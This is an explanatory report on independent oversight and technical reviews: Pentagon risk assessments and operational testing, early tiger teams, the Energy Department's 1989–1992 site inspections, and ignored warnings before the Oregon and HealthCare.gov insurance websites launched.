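Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires every major weapons program to have an independent technical risk assessment before Milestone B, the decision to enter full engineering development, and again before low-rate and full-rate production. The assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that nobody has successfully demonstrated in relevant conditions. In December 2024, Congress dropped the requirement for an assessment at Milestone A, when a program starts to mature its technology, so the first compulsory assessment now comes after engineers have settled much of the design.

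The Pentagon's engineering staff assess the programs the Pentagon controls directly, and the military services assess most of the others, according to the Department of Defense's *DTE&A Resources for Program Officers*. The department's *Independent Technical Risk Assessments* (2018) instructs the leader of each assessment to choose specialists from organisations that do not advocate for the program. Choosing such specialists is harder when the service that wants the weapon also runs the assessment.

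The Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Execution Guidance* (2020) requires the services to give the team technical information and arrange visits to contractors' sites. This duty falls on the government, so the team probably has to rely on the contract or the company's goodwill to get data the contractor has kept, as NASA did with Starliner.

The team rates the risks low, moderate or high and reports to the official who will decide whether the program proceeds. In its template for the summary, the department tells authors not to "get too detailed". A high rating doesn't stop a program, but the defense committees in Congress can ask to see the assessment. No public tally shows how many of the risks these teams identified later caused trouble, so the teams' accuracy is unknown.

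### The operational test office

Congress created the test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter about the office that two Democratic members of Congress sent to the defense secretary (Warren and Norcross, 2026). In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire tests, which measure how well vehicles and their crews survive real weapons.

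The president nominates the director of operational test and evaluation, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the choice. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons and lets the director speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The president can remove the director but must tell Congress why.

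The services carry out the tests themselves, with ordinary troops in conditions as close to combat as possible, so operational testing is mainly validation. The test office approves the plans, can send observers, and writes its own evaluation of the results. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, contractor employees who worked on a weapon may not run its operational tests, and computer simulations alone don't count as a test. But the program under test pays for the tests, so they are not fully independent financially.

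The director has the right to see any Defense Department record that the job requires. In DOT&E's *Timely Provision of Test Data* (2010), the director at the time told the services that this included raw data as well as processed results. The right does not cover data stored only on a contractor's computers.

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major program from moving beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. The test office can therefore delay a program by refusing to approve an inadequate test plan, but it seldom does. In fiscal year 2025, it approved 87 test plans and rejected one. It also rejected one longer-term master plan. In both cases, the program had not set aside enough resources to validate its simulations. Once the tests are complete and the office's director has reported, the department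 can go ahead with production even if the report is damning.

### What the test results show without defect counts

The test office doesn't publish a total of the defects it finds or of those that programs later fix. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) instead gives the number of systems that passed each of its three main judgments:

| Judgment | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
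| Effective: the system can carry out its missions | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable: troops can rely on it, maintain it and use it safely | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable: it can withstand attack, including cyberattack | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Contractors and program offices normally test a weapon for years before operational testing, yet about half of the systems still fell short on effectiveness. Operational tests therefore expose problems that earlier checks missed or that programs knew about but had not fixed. The ratings don't distinguish between the two kinds of problem, or show how many someone else would have found before the weapon was used in combat.

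A single year's figures are too small to show a trend. If the true rate of effective systems were still 53 percent, four or fewer out of 11 would pass by chance in about one year in five. The office also lacked enough data to make at least one of the judgments in 10 of its 28 evaluations in 2025.

### Where tiger teams came from

Aerospace engineers were using the term "tiger team" by the early 1960s. In a 1964 conference paper on program management, J. R. Dempsey and colleagues defined one as a group of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" who track down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. Tiger teams were meant to free good engineers from their usual duties and from reporting lines that might discourage awkward questions.

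In the 1970s the name "tiger team" spread to teams that tried to break into military computers. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers, described one of the best-known attempts in a 1974 report. They got past the protections of Multics, an operating system whose designers had paid unusual attention to security, by exploiting flaws in the hardware, the software and the way people ran it. Richard Linde of the System Development Corporation, a software company that did similar work, described the method a year later. Testers study how the system controls access, list the flaws it might have, try the most promising ones on the machine, and then look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

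Most tiger teams follow a similar course. A senior official writes a charter that sets the question, the deadline and the limits on what the team may do. The leader recruits specialists who have no stake in the answer. Program staff hand over documents and arrange interviews, site visits and sometimes tests. The team gives the program a chance to correct errors of fact, reports to the official and disbands. Other people must then make sure that the program acts on the findings. The Energy Department later used the same name for teams that inspected its nuclear sites.

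A team that breaks into a computer proves that the computer is insecure, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of security because a more skilled team might have succeeded. The same is true of engineering reviews, which is one reason reports of serious problems are easier to evaluate afterwards than reassuring ones.

### Larry Welch's warning on missile defense

In 1997 the Pentagon was developing several "hit-to-kill" interceptors, which destroy a missile by colliding with it, but they kept missing. The heads of three Pentagon offices asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, to review the programs. According to Government Executive, the three included the test office and the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which ran the programs. Larry Welch, a retired general who later led the Air Force's review of its launch failures, chaired the 16-member panel.

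*Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* (Cerniello, 1998) reports that the panel examined four programs and warned of a "rush to failure". Two of the interceptors, the Army's THAAD and one for the Navy, had each failed all four attempts to hit a target. The Army had planned 20 THAAD flights in two years, then cut the number to 13 to avoid delaying deployment, so engineers had little time to learn from one failure before the next flight.

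The panel traced the failures to parts that engineers usually considered low risk. *Rush to Failure* (Government Executive, 1998) quotes the panel as blaming causes that included poor design and workmanship and careless checks on the ground. Because of such failures, expensive flights revealed little about the collision itself, which was the hard part. A year later, Lockheed and the Air Force made a similar misjudgment when they treated the Centaur's software constants as low risk.

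The panel was most worried about national missile defense, a system to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. The Clinton administration planned to develop it in three years and, if necessary, deploy it in three more. The panel thought this schedule was very unlikely to work and recommended more time between flights.

The administration at first kept its schedule, although the head of the missile defense organisation ordered a review. In January 1999, 11 months after the warning, Defense Secretary William Cohen moved the deployment goal from 2003 to 2005, according to the Arms Control Association. When Welch's panel returned that November, it found that the change had reduced the risk but that the program still had late tests and hardware shortages, Boese reported in *NMD Program Again Criticized by Independent Review Panel*. In June 2000 the panel still called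 the schedule high risk. After an interceptor missed its target that July, President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, and the military placed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the panel's warning overstated and said Congress had been right to ignore it in voting in 1999 to deploy a defense as soon as technology allowed. Supporters of a fast schedule reasonably argued that delay would leave the country exposed to attack, but an interceptor that missed its target would not protect the country either.

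THAAD provides the best evidence that the panel was right. It failed in its first six attempts and succeeded in the next two. The Army then stopped flying it until 2005 while engineers developed it further, and since then it has hit its targets consistently, according to Defense One (2022). According to the same article, nobody can be sure how much influence the panel had. The two successes before the pause show that engineers were already fixing some of the faults. The later record supports the panel's advice to slow down, but the Army might have slowed down without that advice.

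### The 2003 task force on space programs

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, sets up task forces on particular problems. Task force members work part-time, rely on briefings, documents and interviews, and can only make recommendations. In 2002 the board and its Air Force counterpart formed a task force on military space programs under Thomas Young, who led the 2018 review of the Webb telescope.

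The task force blamed acquisition reform for weakening the government's engineers. It also found that cost had replaced mission success as the main priority of space programs. Contractors bid low to win, the government based its budgets on those bids, and managers cut tests and engineering when the money ran short. The task force wanted budgets with an 80 percent chance of being enough, including a reserve of 20 to 25 percent. Seven years later, John Casani's panel gave NASA almost the same advice about the James Webb Space Telescope.

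The review used SBIRS, a set of missile-warning satellites, as its main example of how not to run a program. It also described the Future Imagery Architecture, a spy satellite program, as technically flawed and badly underfunded. In 2005 the government cancelled Boeing's work on that program's optical satellites. The first SBIRS satellite built for high orbit did not launch until 2011, years late and after the program's cost had risen to several times the original estimate.

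These outcomes support the diagnosis, though both programs were already clearly in trouble when the experts arrived. The task force could explain why they were failing, but the contracts, designs and budgets it criticised were years old and expensive to undo.

### Data that contractors hold

In June 1997 Boeing and its subcontractor TRW flew a missile defense sensor to see whether it could help distinguish a warhead from decoys. They reported that the flight had met its main objectives despite some problems with the sensor. After a former TRW engineer accused the company of misrepresenting the software's performance, the government asked a group of outside scientists, the Phase One Engineering Team, to evaluate it.

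The team concluded that TRW's software was well designed and worked properly. But it used flight data that Boeing and TRW had already processed rather than the raw data. It therefore could not be certain that the software had worked on the data from that flight, according to GAO's *Missile Defense*. The scientists were independent of TRW, but an error in the company's processing could have affected their evaluation, much as Lockheed's list of constants misled Analex before the Milstar launch.

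The dispute over Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is about who owns the technical data. The Pentagon started the program during acquisition reform and did not buy all the data it would need to maintain the aircraft. GAO reported in 2023 that this had left the military heavily dependent on contractors for repairs. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called the failure to secure the data "a serious mistake". Contractors have a legitimate interest in protecting designs they paid to develop, but the Pentagon, like NASA with Starliner, has little leverage to negotiate so late in the program.

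The testers depended on Lockheed too. They needed a simulator to fly the F-35 against threats that no test range could reproduce. Lockheed was originally supposed to provide it. In 2015 the program gave the job to the Navy, which still needed Lockheed's model of the aircraft. Technical difficulties also slowed the work, and pilots did not finish the simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The law had blocked that step for years, but by then Lockheed had built nearly 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production and the F-35 was already in service.

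### The 2025 cut to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, in an order titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

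The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of civilian posts later fell, then recovered to 45 by January 2026.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Albon (2025), citing unnamed sources in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, had helped trigger the cut. Hegseth's order does not mention the project. In December 2025 Congress changed the law to require the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

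The first effects, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), were that some processes became simpler but the remaining staff had more programs to cover, including some in fields they did not know well. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon 2026) identifies electronic warfare as one of the gaps. Ending contractor support also cut the staff off from test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the database. The director still had a legal right to the data during that time.

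The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 but only 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the cut does not explain the whole drop. Even with fewer programs, the workload rose from about two programs per authorised civilian post to nearly four. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route that skips many of the usual acquisition steps. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

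GAO warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but as Scanlon notes, it did not identify a case of this happening. That is weak evidence that the cut was harmless, because weapons take years to pass from testing to combat and a smaller office is less likely to document the faults that would reveal its failures. The office judged 62 percent of the testing it reviewed in fiscal year 2025 to be adequate, about the same as before, but it was at its old size for the first eight months of that year.

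Outsiders have also lost a way to follow the results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible because the reports list the faults of many weapons together, but some had been public for years, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress has always intended the public to have an unclassified version. The files were still on the site in mid-August, but without links, and POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, posted links to them.

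## Site-wide inspections: the Energy Department's Tiger Teams

Between June 1989 and July 1992, the US Department of Energy sent Tiger Teams to all 35 of its major sites, including the plants and laboratories that designed and built the country's nuclear weapons. The teams inspected whole sites to judge whether the people running them were protecting workers, neighbours and the environment, whereas the Defense Department's tiger teams usually examined one program or computer system.

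### Government sites run by contractors

Companies and universities had worked on nuclear weapons for the government since the Manhattan Project. After World War II, the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, supervised them under a policy of "least interference". Secrecy protected the contractors from outside scrutiny, and most environmental laws did not apply to them until the 1980s.

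GAO's *Department of Energy* (1993) counted about 5,500 federal field staff to supervise 149,000 contract employees, or one for every 27. The department owned the sites, so it had a stronger claim to see the work than NASA had with Starliner. But it had long relied on the contractors for basic information about their performance. Its largest field office, in Albuquerque, had only four of the 11 accountants it needed to review the financial systems of seven contractors.

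In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. On June 27, Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral, announced a ten-point plan to improve safety and make every site comply with environmental law. The plan included the Tiger Teams, the first of which was already at Rocky Flats.

### How a team inspected Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for the department. The laboratory began preparing for its Tiger Team in May 1991, and the team was there from September 23 to November 8. Watkins had ordered every site to assess its own problems and told the teams to judge how well each site had done this.

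Los Alamos published its self-assessment, which had 770 findings, in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos Lab Admits Major Faults, Lists Causes*, the laboratory blamed the complacency and "arrogance" that came from decades of scientific success. It also admitted that many employees thought safety was another division's job.

About half of the laboratory's organisations did not supply comprehensive information for the self-assessment, according to the Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessment of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1991). The staff who assessed environmental problems did not interview anyone or walk through any buildings. They took about half of their findings from earlier audits and the rest from what they already knew.

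The Tiger Team at Los Alamos had separate groups for the environment, for safety and health, and for management. Six of the management group's 13 members worked for the department, and the other seven were private consultants or worked for outside companies. Four of the six department employees came from its Idaho and Oak Ridge offices, which supervised other sites.

The management group's members heard briefings on the self-assessments before and after they arrived. The briefings helped them start quickly but could also have drawn their attention away from problems the laboratory had not noticed. The group then interviewed more than 200 people and read contracts, budgets, procedures, incident reports and earlier audits. It met with the other groups daily to look for common causes.

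Other inspectors examined the workplaces. Tom Row, who led preparations for a similar visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, remembered experts who could spot a hazard in a room that looked harmless to him. They "came with a rule book and they knew the rules", he said in the laboratory's *When Tiger Teams prowled*.

Some of the findings at Los Alamos concerned serious dangers. The county fire department that protected the laboratory had no plans for fighting fires in its major buildings, some of which held nuclear materials or explosives, and its firefighters had little or no training to fight fires there. The laboratory monitored about 90 stacks and vents for radioactive emissions, but not in the way that federal rules had required since 1989. Other findings mattered less. For example, two subcontracts did not expressly let the laboratory stop work for safety reasons, but its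 managers had been doing so anyway and the subcontractors had cooperated.

The team also criticised the department. The Albuquerque office was supposed to send Los Alamos its inspection reports within 45 days but took more than three months on average. In 1990 the laboratory had certified many repairs at one of its reactors as complete, and the department's local office had not responded.

After a visit, the team gave its draft report to the contractor and the department's offices so they could start a corrective action plan. The plan set out the steps, deadline and estimated cost for correcting each problem. The secretary had to approve both the final report and the plan. The Los Alamos report was approved in June 1992, seven months after the team left.

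### What the teams found

The 35 teams reported 8,715 findings, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993). Its site-by-site figures suggest that roughly 3,000 came from the first 16 teams and 5,700 from the other 19. The Department of Energy analysed the two groups separately, in *Analysis of findings from the first sixteen Tiger Team assessments* and later in *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992).

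The later sites did not necessarily have worse problems. The second summary warned against comparing sites by their total number of concerns, because a team might record one concern if a site had no safety program and three if a new program lacked three parts, even though the site with no program could be more dangerous.

At the last 19 sites, the same kinds of problem kept recurring:

| Subject | Number | Main problems |
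|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1,296 findings | Missing written programs and procedures, especially for obeying federal law |
| Safety and health | 165 key concerns | Missing or weak programs (62), ineffective contractor management (61) and broken rules (30) |
| Management | 99 key findings | Weak audits and self-assessments (24) and poor safety planning (19) |

The rows count different things, because a key finding or concern could cover several smaller ones. Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, for example, had 353 findings, of which 243 concerned safety and health and 82 the environment. The inspectors also listed 436 violations of workplace safety rules there, according to Sandia's *Final Action Plan to Tiger Team*.

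The teams identified 58 root causes at the 19 sites. The summary's general explanation was that the sites had not fully shifted from putting their programs first to giving safety and the environment equal importance. Almost two-thirds of the sites had no formal way to find the root causes of their own problems, so they were likely to correct individual faults without fixing the underlying causes.

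### Slow repairs and uncertain closures

By March 31, 1992, the department had approved corrective action plans for 23 sites, covering 5,088 findings. The sites had finished work on 2,048 of these, or 40 percent. Some repairs could take up to seven years, so this was not necessarily a poor result. But the sites had missed their own deadlines for 1,326 of the 3,017 findings due by that date, or 44 percent.

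Officials told GAO that they had lacked money and staff, set unrealistic deadlines and underestimated the work. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had planned to deal with most of its 298 findings in one year but missed the deadline for about half of its corrective actions. New laws and department rules also added work after some plans had been approved.

The department's officials had verified 1,314 of the 2,048 completed repairs and sent 126 cases back to contractors, often because the contractor had not dealt with the root cause. At the four sites they visited, the auditors found that officials were following the procedures for checking contractors' repairs, but did not judge whether the repairs were technically adequate. Checks on the department's own repairs were weaker. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, the local office closed findings that it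 was itself responsible for correcting.

Closing a finding is weak evidence that the problem was fixed unless someone tests the fix. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1992), which covers security inspections separate from the Tiger Teams' work, gives an example from Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. In 1989, inspectors found that people could get restricted documents from the library without needing them for their work. The contractor introduced a new procedure and reviewed it on paper, but nobody tested it by trying to get a document improperly. Inspectors found the same problem in 1991.

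The department told its field offices to consider contractors' responses to the Tiger Teams when setting performance fees. The offices usually did, but gave the responses no separate weight. GAO therefore could not tell whether a contractor that ignored a finding earned any less.

### Hidden hazards or missing paperwork

Most findings concerned missing or inadequate programs, procedures and training, and the contractors or the department already knew about many of them. Of 2,820 safety concerns tallied from the later inspections, 172, or about 6 percent, were in the two most serious of the three categories. The teams also found physical hazards, including rusted and dented drums of hazardous waste, but the published totals do not show how many of these the sites already knew about.

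In its self-assessment, Los Alamos had at least partly identified 71 percent of the Tiger Team's findings and concerns, according to one table in the Department of Energy's report, or 82 percent, according to another. The laboratory had also listed the only concern that the team placed in the most serious category. The department's two supervising offices had identified a smaller share by either count, which suggests that the contractor knew more about the dangers than the officials overseeing it.

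Los Alamos had carried out its self-assessment because the team was coming, so this overlap doesn't show that the visit was unnecessary. At Oak Ridge, Row's staff ran rehearsal inspections and found a laboratory full of instruments that nobody had calibrated as required. Its managers resisted, but technicians calibrated the instruments before the Tiger Team arrived, and the laboratory passed. A repair like this would not appear in the official count. But advance notice also lets a site prepare for the visit and return to its old habits afterwards.

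Missing paperwork can also hide a physical hazard, as it did at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) reports that department inspectors found the laboratory's groundwater monitoring inadequate in 1990. It does not name the inspection, but a Tiger Team was there that March and April. A pool holding used reactor fuel was probably already leaking tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the groundwater.

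The laboratory found the leak only after it installed new wells near the reactor in 1996. The pool was losing six to nine gallons of contaminated water a day and might have been leaking for 12 years. Some samples contained 32 times as much tritium as federal drinking water standards allowed, although experts thought the leak posed little threat to the public.

Brookhaven's own tests had helped to hide the leak. Its staff tested the pool four times between 1989 and 1996 but measured evaporation poorly, so they did not notice the lost water. Two older wells near the reactor were in the wrong place to detect the leak. A 1993 department report stated, based on the laboratory's data, that the pool was not leaking, though it also noted that there was no reliable way to tell. The laboratory's safety staff did not question the tests because they respected the reactor staff who had done them.

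In 1994, an engineer proposed drilling new wells for $15,000 to $30,000, but a panel of laboratory and department officials gave the proposal low priority. Laboratory staff had promised the wells because of the county's environmental requirements. The department evaluated safety and environmental matters at Brookhaven 48 times from 1994 to 1996, but its local office never checked whether the laboratory was meeting those requirements. After the discovery, the department dismissed the contractor that had run Brookhaven for 50 years, mainly because the public no longer trusted it.

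The 1990 inspectors had therefore identified the missing wells as a weakness but had not found the leak. A few water samples from the right places would have been more useful than another review of the laboratory's records, but someone first had to treat installing the wells as urgent.

### Complaints about cost and independence

Researchers at Oak Ridge and elsewhere complained that the inspections took time and money from science. An early estimate put the cost of correcting the problems at Oak Ridge at $1 billion, which probably covered all three of the department's sites there. Staff worked through the night to prepare documents, and demand for technical editors rose sharply. Watkins rejected the complaints. He believed the department had neglected safety and the environment while it concentrated on weapons during the Cold War, and now had to deal with the consequences.

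The Tiger Teams caused only part of the rise in costs. At Los Alamos, overhead spending on safety, health and the environment grew from about $18 million in 1985 to $60 million in 1991, and most of that increase came before the team arrived. The laboratory tried to limit its total overheads to between 25 and 30 percent so that it could compete for research money. The team sympathised but warned that this informal limit should not decide which safety work went ahead.

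These accounts contain no estimate of the injuries or pollution avoided, so nobody can judge from them whether the inspections were worthwhile. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's history, the emphasis on safety lasted, and Row believed the visit "changed the culture". He was describing his own laboratory, but he had also seen the disruption first-hand.

Other critics thought the teams were too close to the department. In The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE Investigators Study Los Alamos Nuclear Waste*, Don Hancock of the Southwest Information and Research Center in Albuquerque said the teams were partly meant to prevent real outside regulation. James Magruder, the official who brought the team to Los Alamos, replied that it answered to the secretary, who was accountable to the public.

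The teams also included experts who worked for contractors. These experts often understood nuclear sites better than the department's own staff, which was short of technical skills. But like the contractors who check software for NASA, they had a reason to please the agency that might hire them again. The team at Los Alamos still criticized the department's offices there, though its members may have withheld other criticism.

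### Oversight after the Tiger Teams

In 1991 the department began follow-up visits called progress assessments, with much smaller teams. It planned about 12 a year but had completed only six by the end of 1992. The first five reports described improvements, along with continuing weaknesses in self-assessment and in how sites corrected problems.

The department also stationed safety staff at some sites, but it had too few of them. GAO found that the department's rules did not require managers to respond to the safety staff's findings.

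The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency outside the department, provides a more independent check. It began work in October 1989, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (1991), and advises the energy secretary on safety at the department's defense nuclear sites. The secretary can reject its formal recommendations.

By 1997 the department had an Office of Oversight, which investigated the Brookhaven leak. The office also criticised a new policy of supervising contractors less and relying more on performance measures, because such measures were a poor way to monitor a site's daily safety work. The Air Force was making similar cuts to its launch checks in those years.

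Complaints about excessive supervision returned later. Physics Today's *Nuclear security agency and weapons labs at odds* (2012) reported that critics blamed federal micromanagement for hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs at the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) listed too many outside reviews, particularly by the safety board, among the laboratories' recurring problems. Brookhaven's 48 evaluations show that more reviews do not guarantee better safety, but the complaints came largely from the people under review.

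The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments now conducts its inspections. According to Probst's (2024) *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues*, the office reviewed how nine contractors had handled 3,898 safety issues from 2019 to 2023. The Department of Energy (2024) reported that the contractors had managed three out of four issues adequately. But they had trouble finding the causes of problems and correcting the more complex ones on time, as many sites had in the early 1990s. In one case, a falling object struck a worker and could have killed them. Two more near-misses followed before the contractor finished determining the cause of the first.

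## Correct warnings that did not change the project: government IT

Reviewers can find a defect without getting anyone to fix it. The Energy Department's contractors were often late in correcting what the Tiger Teams found, but their plans set a deadline and a cost for each correction. Large government computer projects often set neither for their corrections. In 2012 and 2013, outside reviewers warned that two health insurance websites, Oregon's and the federal government's, were in serious trouble. Managers of both projects kept to a launch date of October 1, 2013. Oregon's site did not open to the public that day, and the federal site kept breaking down.

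### The federal rule on state systems

Federal money helps states run many benefit programs and pay for the computer systems they use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can require an independent check of a state's system for Medicaid (health coverage for people with low incomes), children's health insurance, child support, child welfare or foster care. The rule, *Independent Verification and Validation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers projects at risk of missing a legal deadline or critical milestone, going over budget or failing. It also covers states that don't involve the officials who run the benefit program, or that repeatedly buy without competition.

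HHS explained in the Federal Register (2010) that it first assesses a project and then decides whether to require independent verification and validation. It had reworded the rule so that it could step in before a state missed a deadline.

The state normally hires the verification and validation provider, which must be independent of the state unless HHS makes an exception. The contract needs HHS approval in advance and must name the key people who will do the work. Federal money covers part of the fee. One commenter wanted HHS to pay all of it because the review is mandatory, but HHS kept its usual funding shares.

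The checker examines the technical work and how the state and its contractor manage the project. It must send its results to the federal agencies at the same time as to the state, so state officials can't hold back a bad report. But the rule doesn't require the state to act on the findings or even respond to them. HHS can recover money from a project that seriously departs from its approved plan, but that is a drastic penalty for ignoring one recommendation.

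### Oregon's red ratings

Oregon created a public corporation, Cover Oregon, to run a website where residents could compare insurance plans and apply for financial help. A state agency, the Oregon Health Authority, managed the software project until Cover Oregon took over in May 2013. Oracle supplied the software and the consultants who adapted it. The Health Authority issued Oracle 43 purchase orders worth about $132 million. Most of the consulting orders paid Oracle by the hour, whether or not it completed the work.

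Maximus, a consulting firm, monitored the project's quality for both the Health Authority and Cover Oregon. The main account of its work is First Data's *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014), a review for the governor's office. The assessment described Maximus's quarterly reports to the Health Authority as straightforward, detailed and comprehensive. Maximus also sent Cover Oregon a monthly report on 23 subjects. From June 2012 to September 2013, it overwhelmingly rated the project's overall health, governance and communication red, meaning high risk.

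| Date | Warning | What managers did or told others |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Maximus warned that the state would carry more of the risk if it did not hire a company to manage the whole job | The state went ahead without one |
| September 2012 | A state representative, citing Maximus's August report, warned the governor of a "fiasco" | The governor's office was assured that the problems had been addressed |
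| February 2013 | Cover Oregon's internal report rated scope, schedule and quality red | A report to federal officials rated most subjects yellow or green |
| May 2013 | Several reports warned that some functions would probably not be ready | The project's own assessment put delivery on schedule, though at high risk |
| July 2013 | A quality report noted that discussion of a slow launch had stayed internal | Cover Oregon told the governor's office that it might launch in stages but was on track |
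| September 2013 | Maximus advised withholding Oracle's payments until lawyers had reviewed its performance | On September 30, Cover Oregon told the governor's office that the site would not open the next day |

Rocky King, Cover Oregon's executive director, told a legislative oversight committee every month that the project was on track. Several committee members told First Data that they had never received Maximus's reports or even known about its role. The representative who wrote to the governor had seen one, so the reports were not secret, but nobody made sure the committee got them.

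Some of the project's reports to federal officials also left out Maximus's ratings. If Maximus had sent its reports directly to those officials, as the federal rule requires for the reviews it covers, they would have seen red ratings where the project reported yellow and green.

In March 2014 the public still could not use Cover Oregon's website without help from an insurance agent or community worker. According to a report by the House Oversight Democrats, the state spent millions of dollars on staff to enrol people by hand. On April 25 Cover Oregon's board voted to switch to the federal website.

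### Why managers discounted the warnings

Many of the people First Data interviewed said that the project's leaders considered red ratings normal for a project with so much to build and so little time. The leaders had a point, because if every ambitious project is rated red, a manager can't use the rating to tell which one will fail. The details in Maximus's reports were more informative. In September 2013, for example, it reported that Oracle's new releases were breaking more features than they repaired. A monthly count of working functions, compared with the number needed by October 1, might have been harder for leaders to dismiss as normal.

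King told the legislators that he was nervous about the deadline but believed Oracle's assurances that it could be met. He was passing on the contractor's opinion even though the state was paying for an outside one.

King also had an incentive to report optimistically, because under the board's policy he was complying with its rules only if the project was on track for October 1. The board relied on his updates and kept voting that he was in compliance until September 2013. On October 17, after the missed launch, he again reported that he was complying, but the board disagreed.

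The project's list of risks also made it look safer than it was. A week before the planned launch, the list showed 139 risks as closed, but only 36 percent of those entries had a closing date, and staff had closed some without reducing the danger. In February 2013, for example, a manager closed a risk about poor coordination between related projects, citing new "disciplined processes" for making decisions. Maximus's April report still rated the matter red and repeated a recommendation from the previous November that Cover Oregon define who was responsible for what. That report was not final until June 5, less than four months before the launch.

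Cover Oregon's managers did not expect the site to be missing altogether, so their backup plan covered only outages of a day or two. Federal officials told Cover Oregon in June 2013 that its backup plans needed work.

First Data interviewed 67 people and received more than 3,200 documents, but its client was the governor's office, which also chose the questions. Its finding that the governor's staff had received false assurances therefore deserves some caution. Oracle refused to let First Data interview the project's staff, apart from a senior architect who had joined in November 2013. Oracle blamed the state for unclear requirements, poor control of changes, late test cases and the lack of a company to manage the whole job. Maximus had also criticised the requirements and the lack of such a company.

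When Governor John Kitzhaber announced the findings in March 2014, he said the Health Authority's director would resign, according to Northwest News Network's *Independent Audit Outlines Problems At Cover Oregon* (2014).

### The warnings before HealthCare.gov

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a part of HHS, built HealthCare.gov for people in states without their own insurance website. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) counted 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013, all of which formally reached CMS's senior leaders or project managers.

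Some warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 highly critical technical reports, but they went only to CMS's technical staff, who couldn't change the plan. The firm found a large number of coding defects in February 2013, and in April it listed poor planning for the site's capacity among the ten greatest risks. The consulting firm McKinsey reviewed the program's management early that year, and its recommendations went only to senior officials, who could change the plan. CMS's chief technician on the project said that the technical staff did not know what McKinsey had found.

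This split doesn't explain everything, because a technical adviser had already sent CMS's leaders six explicit reports between June and October 2012. They acted only weakly on some of the advice. When reviewers recommended putting one person in charge, CMS chose its chief operating officer but did not formally announce the appointment or define the job. It also left the post of deputy chief operating officer vacant until November 2013.

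From February 2012, the main contractor, CGI Federal, also warned CMS in its weekly reports that late decisions about what the site should do were delaying the work. Its managers followed the usual chain of command and later said they should have gone straight to the head of CMS. CGI Federal was less open about its own work. When CMS asked for a live demonstration of the insurance application a month before the launch, the company provided still pictures of the software. CMS noted the contractor's delays and poor performance but never issued a corrective action plan, a formal demand to fix them.

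CMS never seriously considered postponing the launch. The law required insurance marketplaces to be operating by January 1, 2014, but let HHS set the enrolment dates. A delay would have given people less time to enrol and embarrassed the administration, which was defending a contested law. After the site broke down, CMS brought in outside experts and concentrated on the most urgent repairs. Within two months the site could handle heavy use, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. Some of the faults could therefore have been repaired fairly quickly, although engineers probably found them more easily once people were using the site.

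Oregon's website and HealthCare.gov show that a project can receive specific, accurate warnings for more than a year without changing course. Investigators studied these two projects because they failed, so the cases can't show how often a red rating is right. Other projects may have received equally alarming reports and launched successfully.

### Checks at the Department of Homeland Security

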